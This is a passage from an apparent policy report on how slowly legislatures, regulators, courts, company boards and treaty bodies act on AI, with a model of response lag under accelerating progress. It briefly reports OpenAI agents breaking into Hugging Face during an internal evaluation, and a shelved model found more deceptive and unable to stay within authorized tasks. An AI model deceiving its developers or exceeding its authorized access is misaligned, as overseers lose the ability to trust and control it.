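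California had several advantages. Democrats controlled the governorship and had large majorities in both houses, so Wiener did not need a bipartisan deal. Its legislature works to fixed dates, with an annual deadline for passing bills and another for the governor to sign or veto them. The law puts its main duties directly on companies, so most of those duties did not have to wait for an agency to write detailed rules.

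Still, one year understates how long California took. Wiener had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53. Counting from the first bill, California took almost 23 months and ended up with a weaker law, mostly about disclosure. That is still less time than the EU took to get from its proposal to the Parliament's negotiating position.

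If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with the three-year override, the law could displace state rules that companies were already following.

### Which delays are worth having?

The requirements that slow down US agencies exist to let the public take part, spare small businesses needless costs and make agencies check their reasoning. There is some evidence that the checking changes rules. White House reviewers looked at 12 of the 16 rules GAO examined, and 10 of them changed as a result, five in the text of the rule itself. GAO did not judge whether the changes were improvements. One change reduced the time that makers of dietary supplements had to keep reserve samples from three years to two, which may have corrected an excessive demand or simply pleased the industry.

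The AI Act is a better example of a useful delay, though an unplanned one. If the EU had kept to its average of a year and a half, it would have finished the law around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Council was already discussing general-purpose AI by then, but legislators wrote most of the duties for large models afterward. A faster process could have produced a law that barely covered the systems that now cause the most concern, and the EU would have needed to start amending it almost at once.

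For ten months, companies had duties under the Act but the Commission had no scientific panel. This delay is harder to defend because nobody was using the time to consult the public or improve the law. Small staffs make such delays more likely, since the same few officials have to write guidance, recruit experts and watch the companies.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules for several reasons. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and it would have been unreasonable to punish companies that lacked this guidance. Large European companies had also campaigned for a pause, and the Commission was worried about competitiveness. Changing the dates required a new law. This amendment took ten months at most, since the EU had delayed key rules by September 2026. The original Act took much longer, but the amendment was far simpler and had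 a deadline of August, when the old rules would otherwise have applied.

Most of the delay in Washington since July is deadlock, but deadlock can reflect a real disagreement. Whether Congress should override state laws is a question about who governs, and a quick vote would not make the losers accept the answer. The president and the Speaker, by contrast, dispute that the problem needs a law at all, and more staff or a shorter procedure would do little about that. According to Parekh's summary, the *Times* found similar obstacles elsewhere: national politics, limited technical knowledge, and fear of falling behind in a race for economic and military power. Many countries are waiting for the United States and China to move first. The *Times* concluded that the gap between technology and policy is one of the widest ever. Its 20-odd interviews can't establish that, but some were with lawmakers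 describing their own institutions, including a British member of Parliament who said that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

Even without the deadlock, the process would be long. Suppose a legislature drafted a bill as quickly as Trahan and Obernolte did (three and a half months), passed it as quickly as California passed SB 53 (nine months), and left the details to an agency that matched the fastest rule in GAO's sample (one year). That would take about two years, not counting time for companies to prepare. A law that needed no further rules could be ready in about half that time. For comparison, OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, two years and three months before December 2026.

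## How long do courts, company boards and treaty talks take?

A civil lawsuit in a US federal court usually takes close to three years to reach trial. The treaties below took from six months to about 17 years to come into force. A company board can act in a day. Courts and treaty negotiators sometimes move much faster than usual, but a quick court order or board decision generally binds only one company or government.

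### From lawsuit to final judgment

Judges can't open a case themselves. US federal courts decide only real disputes, in which someone can show an injury that a ruling would remedy, and they don't give advice on questions that may come up later. A court therefore usually has to wait until a practice has hurt someone or is about to, while a legislature can ban it before anyone has tried it. AdExchanger's *AI Is Moving Fast. The Law, Not So Much* reports that the federal judge Allison Burroughs answered "Yes" when someone at a privacy conference asked whether technology was outpacing the law.

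In the year to June 30, 2026, the median time from filing to a civil trial in federal district courts was 33.7 months, up from 28.3 months five years earlier, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The median was 18.8 months in eastern Virginia and 73.3 months in eastern California, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the rest of the country. In northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the median was 29.9 months.

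Few civil cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* counts 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025, and only 1,462 of them, or about one in 240, ended during a trial. In the rest, the parties settled, or a judge dismissed the case or ruled without a trial. The median civil case in the latest figures took 6.9 months. But other companies learn little from a settlement about what the law requires, so the quick cases are often the least useful for setting a rule.

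The loser can then appeal. The median time to a final order was 9.9 months from the notice of appeal and 33.9 months from the original filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*. The second figure is only slightly longer than the wait for a trial because most appeals come from cases that never went to trial. In the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, the medians were 15.3 and 48.9 months.

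*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles without permission to build AI products. The companies answer that training a model on published work is "fair use", an exception in US copyright law. More than fifteen months passed before a panel of judges combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to one judge, Sidney Stein. The two sides also spent a long time on discovery, in which each has to hand over evidence, and fought over access to millions of ChatGPT conversations.

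In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

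By early December, more than 35 months after the *Times* sued, Stein had not ruled. If a ruling came that month and the loser appealed, an appeal of median length would end around March 2028, and the Supreme Court could still take the case. OpenAI's best public model was a version of GPT-4 when the case began and GPT-6.2 Astra three years later.

The ruling may also leave some questions open. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Companies could win on training and then face years of litigation over how their products use the web.

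A court can partly make up for the harm from delay in this case. If the publishers win, OpenAI may have to pay damages for copying it did years earlier. Damages work much less well for harm that money can't repair, so people who fear such harm ask for a faster kind of court order.

### Court orders within weeks

A preliminary injunction stops someone from doing something while the lawsuit about it continues. *Explaining preliminary injunction* (Rijo, 2026) lists four factors that judges weigh when deciding whether to grant one: whether the party asking for it is likely to win the case, whether that party would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, the hardship on each side, and the public interest.

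After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. Anthropic had asked for an injunction by March 9, and Judge Rita Lin scheduled a conference for the next day, according to beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* (2026).

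Lin granted the injunction on March 26, 27 days after the president's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the measures until the case ended, but took effect only after seven days. The Pentagon could still choose other suppliers by lawful means. Lin wrote that the government usually applied the supply-chain label to foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

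The final decisions also came within months, but they conflicted. In August Lin struck down the supply-chain designation. Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a different law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The appeals court took about six and a half months, compared with its median of 11.8 months. Courts can evidently move quickly when a large company says that each week is costing it money, but Anthropic's early victory didn't settle whether it could get military contracts.

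Lin also had an easier task than a judge would have in a case about a dangerous model. The government had already acted, and Lin could read its orders. A judge asked to stop a company from training a model would have to predict what the model might do, often from evidence that only the company holds.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and the parties spent part of the summer arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for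 order to halt ChatGPT development*).

Florida's motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It also cites the company's public support for regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if Florida wins, the order would apply only to OpenAI. Its competitors could continue, which is the worst outcome for a company in the two-company race described earlier. California has also sued OpenAI over the break-in.

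How quickly a court acts also depends on the plaintiff. Minnesota passed a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people, due to take effect on August 1, 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI waited nearly three months after the governor signed the ban before asking for an emergency order on July 29. The judge refused two days later and refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited so long, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court took 37 days to make the second decision, less than half the time xAI had waited before suing.

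### What a company's board can do

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large deals, and can tell managers to delay a product. Boards of large American companies typically meet seven or eight times a year. A board that knows about a problem doesn't need to wait for its next regular meeting, because directors can call a special meeting at short notice and, in most companies, can act without meeting if they all agree in writing.

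Directors depend mostly on managers to learn of a product release. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, later said the board had found out about the release on Twitter. Outside directors usually have other jobs and no staff of their own, so they may be unable to tell whether a technical briefing has left out something important. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns and said managers would brief it on the safety tests for major models. This fixes part of the problem, but the committee still gets much of its information from the company it is supposed to check.

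On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had discussed this privately for some weeks, but they voted and announced the decision on the same day. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it and gave almost no details. Unusually, the directors belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

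Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted less than five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many had a financial reason as well as loyalty to Altman, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on November 21, the company announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat.

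The directors had legal authority to act but could not sustain their decision once the staff and the largest investor opposed it. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because lawyers who later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more employees on its side, or it might have faced the same revolt with more money at stake.

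OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a more relevant example. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI acted before the public had the model and didn't need a regulator to write a rule first.

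This was real restraint, but OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the dropped model was due. A company that holds back a release can also keep running the model on its own computers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation. The decision is good evidence that a company will accept a short product delay, but much weaker evidence that it would stop training a model while its competitors continued.

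Directors also answer to a narrower group than legislators do. In an ordinary American company, they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike that balance. People a model might harm have no vote on the board and usually no right to see the model's test results.

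### Why treaties take so long

Governments first negotiate a treaty's text and then sign it, which shows their support but in most cases doesn't yet bind them. Each government then has to ratify the treaty, usually with its legislature's approval. In the United States, this takes two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified it, and only for those countries. If the parties don't trust each other, they also need a way to verify that everyone complies.

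Three well-known agreements took very different lengths of time:

| Agreement | Negotiation | Open for signature | In force | Start of talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | December 1986 to September 1987 | September 16, 1987 | January 1, 1989 | 25 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to June 1968 | July 1, 1968 | March 5, 1970 | about four and a half years |
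| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to September 1992 | January 13, 1993 | April 29, 1997 | about 17 years |

The table's starting dates leave out a lot of earlier work. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, so the full decision cycle for the Montreal Protocol was closer to 14 years than two. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, which gave the protocol's negotiators a framework. The negotiators also had few chemical producers to deal with, and the largest came to support international limits. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, seven years before the United States put forward the draft the table counts from.

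The rules for entry into force caused some of the remaining differences. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, followed by a 180-day wait. A low threshold gets a treaty into force sooner, but it can leave important countries outside. France and China had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and neither joined until 1992.

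Verification can take longer than all the other stages. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For two decades they concentrated on sites governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons program, and in 1997 the agency approved a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. The Chemical Weapons Convention had detailed inspection rules from the start, which is partly why the talks lasted so long. The United States, the last country with declared stockpiles, finished destroying them only in 2023.

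Negotiators can go much faster when they ask for less. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and a convention requiring countries to notify others quickly of such accidents was in force by October 27, six months later. Chatham House cites Chernobyl as a disaster that led governments to accept safety rules experts had long wanted. But the convention only required governments to share information, not to change or close any reactors. Negotiators also finished the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests quickly once final talks began, and it needed no inspectors.

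A treaty that required AI developers to report serious incidents might be as simple as the Chernobyl convention. One that limited how they train models would probably resemble the arms agreements, since each side would want proof that its competitors were not training in secret. Governments would have to agree on what inspectors could see in a data center and then set up an organization to carry out inspections. Both tasks would take time, but governments could start on them before the treaty was finished.

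### The AI agreements so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. A committee began drafting it in 2022, after more than two years of preparatory work by another committee, and the organization adopted the text in May 2024. The treaty opened for signature that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from member countries. By the end of 2025, almost 16 months after the signing ceremony, it was still not in force.

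The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how much the convention would restrain developers. Countries agree to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but they may choose how far to apply the convention's specific duties to private companies. They can exempt activities that protect national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. The convention has no inspectors and sets no limit on what models can do. It was therefore much easier to agree on than a treaty to restrain the most advanced models would be, but reaching agreement still took years.

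The United Nations has begun with expert advice and discussion. In September 2024 its members committed to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. They took another 11 months to agree on how both would work. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections, about 17 months after the commitment. It scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the next for 2027 in New York.

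The panel's job is to summarize research in a yearly report without telling governments what to do. Neither body can bind a country or a company. A panel might still shorten later talks by giving negotiators a common account of the risks, but a yearly report is a slow way to follow systems that improve markedly within months. Chatham House finds that most international work on AI goes no further than transparency, risk categories or voluntary restraint, and attributes this more to politics than to procedure.

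### How the five kinds of institution compare

The times below don't all start at the same point. Court times, for instance, start when someone files a lawsuit or asks for an order, and leave out the months or years before that. The entries for legislatures and regulators come from the laws and studies described earlier.

| Institution | Typical time | Fastest example above | Can it bind a developer based elsewhere? |
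|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | about 1.5 years for an ordinary EU law; 39 months for the AI Act | just under 12 months (California's SB 53) | Yes, if the developer does business there |
| Regulators | 2.5 to 4 years for a major US rule | about one year | Yes, within the limits of the law that they enforce |
| Courts | 33.7 months to a US civil trial | 2 days to refuse an emergency order; about 17 days to grant an injunction | Only if the court has authority over that developer |
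| Company boards | days to months | one day (OpenAI, 2023) | No, only their own company, though in every country where it works |
| Treaty bodies | about 2 to 17 years from first talks to entry into force | six months after the accident (Chernobyl notification convention) | Only through a country that has joined and has power over the developer |

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its offices are. This gives European legislators influence over American and Chinese developers, but only while those developers want European customers. A company can withdraw a product from Europe and keep improving it at home. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, people in Europe can still get it, and regulators have difficulty fining a company with no staff or property there. Courts have the same difficulty, because a judge who orders a foreign company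 to stop may need a foreign court to enforce the order.

Treaties can reach those developers if their home governments join. The United States and China matter most because the leading developers are there. The Montreal Protocol pressured governments that stayed out by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, but the countries that design and make the chips would have to agree first.

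## Why would the same delay do more harm when AI moves faster?

A law that takes two and a half years to prepare will be ready in time if the danger it addresses is three years away. If AI progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and the legislature doesn't speed up, the same law will be about 11 months too late, because AI developers get more done during the same delay.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument at length in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect "a century in a decade", in which AI able to replace human researchers produces as much new technology in ten years or less as would take a hundred years at the last century's pace.

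### A century in a decade

Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort could grow about 25-fold a year once it equals the human total. They multiply two trends to get this figure. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

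Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to fit a century of progress into a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

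The forecast depends on its allowance for experiments, which is a guess. A million extra theorists would add little to a field that can't advance without new experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up most and drug development much less. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries or companies agree to slow down.

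### Asymmetric acceleration

Acceleration causes trouble because technology speeds up while people still need as long as ever to read a report, learn a subject or come to trust a negotiating partner. If every process ran ten times as fast, including the thinking of ministers and judges, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and nobody would be more rushed than before.

Many institutions also follow fixed schedules. Forethought gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must give at least 15 days' notice before its advisory committees meet. In 2020, its advisers met to discuss Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced their trial results. The notice rule explains at most part of that gap, since the companies didn't apply for authorization until November 20, about three weeks before the meeting.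 But the example shows how a short, sensible waiting period can do more harm when each day matters more.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another of his kind. Amodei argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He also thinks governments usually have good reasons to be slow, because they shouldn't use their dangerous powers hastily.

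To illustrate asymmetric acceleration, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. In another version, technology advances at its historical speed, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of normal waking time.

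The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who was attorney general and took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Graham Allison writes in the *Christian Science Monitor*'s *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Robert Kennedy had no doubt that a choice forced in the first 48 hours would have been an air strike on the missile sites, followed by an invasion. The Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons that the president didn't know about, and Allison thinks the commander would almost certainly have used them.

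Robert Kennedy isn't an ideal witness. His memoir came out after his death, a White House speechwriter helped put it together, and its heroic picture of his own role influenced historians for decades, according to *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007). On this point, though, other evidence supports him. His files contain a draft speech in which the president would have announced an air strike, and White House recordings show the president leaning toward one on the first day. The leaders also changed their minds during the extra days. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, the final deal included concessions that neither leader would have accepted before war seemed close.

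The figure of 31 hours is less convincing, because much of the 13 days went on advisers arguing and diplomats exchanging messages. Faster technology wouldn't have sped up the arguments, but it could have shortened the time until the missiles were ready to fire, which was the deadline that worried the Americans. So the whole crisis probably wouldn't have run ten times as fast, and the advisers would have reached the deadline while they were still arguing.

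### A simple model

A rough model illustrates how much AI progress would have to accelerate for a timely response to become a late one. Its inputs don't describe any particular danger.

Let G be the amount of AI progress between the first usable warning of a danger and the point at which a response comes too late. G is measured in years at the reference pace, the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Let r be the current speed of progress relative to that pace. The time available, or response window, is then:

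response window = G / r

The institution also needs time to respond:

response lag = detection + decision + implementation

A response is in time only if the lag is shorter than the window for acting. The lag includes detection time, because a warning can exist for months before anyone with the power to act notices it.

Suppose G is 3 years and the lag is 2.5 years. This lag is fairly optimistic for a new law. By the earlier estimate, a fast legislature and a fast agency would together need about two years, and the other six months allow for noticing the problem and giving companies time to prepare. The value of G is illustrative, chosen to describe a danger that the institution could only just manage at the reference pace.

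Apart from 1 and 10, the values of r below come from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| r | Source of the value | Response window | When the response takes effect | Progress past the danger point by then, in years at the reference pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reference pace | 36 months | 6 months early | none |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative estimate | 33 months | 3 months early | none |
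| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers included | 26 months | 4 months late | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 19 months | 11 months late | 1.75 |
| 3 | a high value that METR considers possible | 12 months | 18 months late | 4.5 |
| 10 | illustration | 3.6 months | 26 months late | 22 |

With these inputs, the response is late whenever r is above 1.2, which is G divided by the lag. Most of METR's range is above that. AI therefore doesn't have to bring a century in a decade, or anything close to it, for a legislature to miss a deadline that it would once have met. (The tenfold speed-up in the thought experiments is also a different quantity from an r of 10, because it describes technology in general and r describes AI.)

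The same delay does more harm when AI moves faster because developers make more progress during it, as the last column shows. However fast AI moves, the response can never be more than 2.5 years late, since it takes that long to prepare, but there is no such limit on how much progress developers can make in that time. When r is 1.9, the law takes effect after AI has gone 1.75 years' worth of progress past the danger point. When r is 10, AI has gone 22 years' worth past it, and the systems may have little in common with those that prompted the warning.

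Acceleration matters most for dangers that give a moderate amount of warning, enough for a slow institution at the old speed but not at the new one. If G is 10 years, the same institution acts in time until r reaches 4. If G is only 1 year, it is 18 months late even at the reference pace, and faster progress makes it later still.

Hacking may be a danger with little warning. AI models took eight months to go from beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one. If r was 1.9, the same progress would have taken about 15 months at the reference pace. This conversion is crude because METR measured general progress at Anthropic, while the models that beat the hardest network came from OpenAI. Even so, an institution that needed 2.5 years to respond to the first of these results would have been too late at either pace, so acceleration made the problem worse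 but didn't create it.

In the model, an institution can also make up for a higher r by shortening its lag or starting earlier. When r is 1.9, it can cut its lag from 30 months to 19, or act on a warning that comes 4.75 years' worth of progress before the danger instead of 3. When r is 10, the warning would have to come 25 years' worth of progress ahead, and few people would believe a warning that early. Rules and agreements already in force avoid most of the lag, which is one reason to value coordination before a takeoff.

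### What else gets worse

The model treats a response as a single law that is either in time or late. In practice, governments rarely get the rules for a new technology right at the first attempt, so they adopt a rule, see how it works and correct it. If each round takes two and a half years, governments can complete 40 rounds during a century of technological change at the ordinary pace. If the same change happens within a decade, they can complete only four, and each correction has to deal with what would ordinarily be 25 years of change.

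Correcting even a clear failure can take years. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, about six years passed before the stronger model agreement for inspections. If technology had been moving ten times as fast, those six years would have brought as much change as 60 years at the actual pace.

When AI progresses faster, far more new cases arise in each year that a rule is in force, so officials could learn more from each round of rulemaking. They would still need time to investigate those cases and agree on what went wrong.

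Faster progress also gives the same officials more to decide at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that an intelligence explosion could raise within a few years, including engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones, armies that obey one person without question, legal rights for digital minds, and claims to resources in space. The same heads of government, legislative leaders and small groups of technical experts would have to deal with many of these.

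When AI moves faster, questions could arise faster than an office can settle them. For example, an office that can settle four major questions a year would keep up if three arose each year at the reference pace. If r is 1.9 and questions arise in proportion, the office would get 5.7 a year and fall behind by 1.7 each year. After three years, about five questions would be waiting, and a new one would wait roughly 15 months before anyone started on it. The response lag would grow from 30 months to 45, even though the officials worked just as quickly as before. An office that was already overloaded would fall behind sooner.

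Amodei expects a queue like this for new drugs. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and AI could produce many more candidates than the agencies can handle. In medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will delay good drugs than that they will miss dangerous ones. When a regulator is overloaded, people can therefore wait longer both for protection from dangerous products and for access to useful ones.

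Diplomats and military leaders could face similar competition for their time. Forethought's *Project Ideas* expects rapid technological growth to produce powerful new weapons whose strategic effects nobody understands and for which countries have no established norms. It cites President Kennedy's estimate that the risk of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to war was "between 1 in 3 and even". A government in the middle of such a crisis would have little attention left for a treaty on AI training, even if its own experts thought the treaty was urgent.

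Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect, because a rule reflects what its drafters knew when they wrote it. If two years pass between drafting and enforcement, the rule is behind by two years' worth of progress at the reference pace, 3.8 years' worth when r is 1.9, and 20 years' worth when r is 10. The EU AI Act's computing threshold is a mild example, since reasoning models soon made it less informative.

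Lawmakers can keep a rule more up to date by writing it faster, but then they have less time to find its mistakes. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a government may rush through badly designed regulation, or adopt well-designed regulation that doesn't keep up with events. They expect worse trouble between countries, which have weaker common institutions and usually need years or decades to develop good norms. Existing agreements might also weaken as conditions change. Their argument assumes that superintelligence arrives, and they offer no measurements, but the EU's experience fits what they say about domestic regulation.

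Lawmakers also have a reason to wait, because they might write the wrong rule. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that mostly required companies to be open about their safety work. Amodei explains that stricter laws might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer milder laws, since it would have had to obey stricter ones. But the reasoning is the same as in Collingridge's dilemma. Faster progress makes that dilemma harder because it shortens the time between when lawmakers know enough to write a good rule and when it is too late to apply one.

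### Testing the model

The model holds r constant, although AI is now speeding up the research that produces better AI. If r starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, the 19-month window shrinks to about 13 months, and the response is 17 months late instead of 11. An official who measured the pace only at the start would overestimate the window by about six months.

Measurements also lag behind events. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, r could fall if the recent speed-up came from a one-time improvement in training methods, or if researchers run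 short of computing power for experiments. The window would then get longer again.

Officials can't know G in advance either. They have to decide how seriously to take a warning before they know how far away the danger is, and people often agree only in hindsight on which warning was the first usable one. Officials can still use the model to estimate the odds of responding in time. Suppose an official thinks G is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 years. With a lag of 2.5 years, the response is in time in two of the three cases at the reference pace. When r is 1.9, it is in time only if G is 5 years, and then by less than two months. When r is 10, it is late in all three cases.

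The lag may not stay at 2.5 years. Detection, at least, should speed up as AI progress does, because alarming results will come more often. If detection takes six months at the reference pace and speeds up in proportion to r, it would take about three months when r is 1.9. The response would then be eight months late instead of 11. But frequent evidence doesn't guarantee action. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun.

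Politicians may also decide faster once they can see the danger. Amodei writes that many policymakers became more open to action in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed what AI could do in cybersecurity, though he worries that their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Urgency tends to come after officials have used up much of the available time. Suppose they spend a year on the ordinary process before an incident alarms them. With r at 1.9, they would have seven months left for work that normally takes 18, so they would have to cut the time it takes by about 60 percent. Most of that work would be passing the law and putting it into effect.

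AI could help officials respond, since it can draft rules, summarize public comments and forecast the effects of a policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very advanced AI advisers might help a great deal, but they also point out that civil servants working on sensitive subjects in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the most powerful public models in 2025. Better advice would also do little to shorten some delays. Politicians serve terms that last years, and countries need time to negotiate treaties even if they have excellent drafts.

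Delay matters much less when people can repair the harm. A government can compensate workers who lost their jobs, for example, although they will have gone without the income in the meantime. A response that is 11 months late allows roughly 11 more months of such harm, but it is still worth having. If the harm is permanent, such as a small group's lasting seizure of power, a response that is one month late may be as useless as one that is two years late, so a rise in r from 1 to 1.4 could be as bad as a rise to 10.

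Faster progress can also do enough good to outweigh some of the harm from late rules. For example, a patient could get an effective cancer drug five years sooner than they would in a slower, better-regulated world. Forethought's paper claims that rapid progress would make it harder for people to make good decisions, and the model supports only that claim. The paper doesn't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

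The argument depends most on the assumption that institutions don't speed up along with AI. Changing r or G alters how late a response is, and the permanence of the harm determines how much the lateness matters. But if institutions sped up as much as AI did, they would be no later than before in terms of AI progress, and the argument would fail. In the model, they could speed up less than AI and still respond in time, because they start with six months to spare. When r is 1.9, they would have to work about 1.6 times as fast as before, which seems possible given that California passed its law on advanced AI in nine months. When r is 10, they would have to work more than eight times as fast and fit two and a half years of detection, decision and implementation into 3.6 months. Among the cases described so far, only company boards and judges issuing emergency orders have acted that quickly.

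## Can institutions act within weeks in an emergency?

Governments have sometimes done within weeks what normally takes them years. In 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks. In 1963, after ten days of talks, three nuclear powers agreed to ban most nuclear tests. In 2023, an order from one Italian official led OpenAI to block ChatGPT throughout Italy. If governments could act this fast in an AI emergency, it would be too pessimistic to assume that institutions don't speed up along with AI. But the dates of these cases also show that people had done much of the work beforehand.

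### Money within weeks

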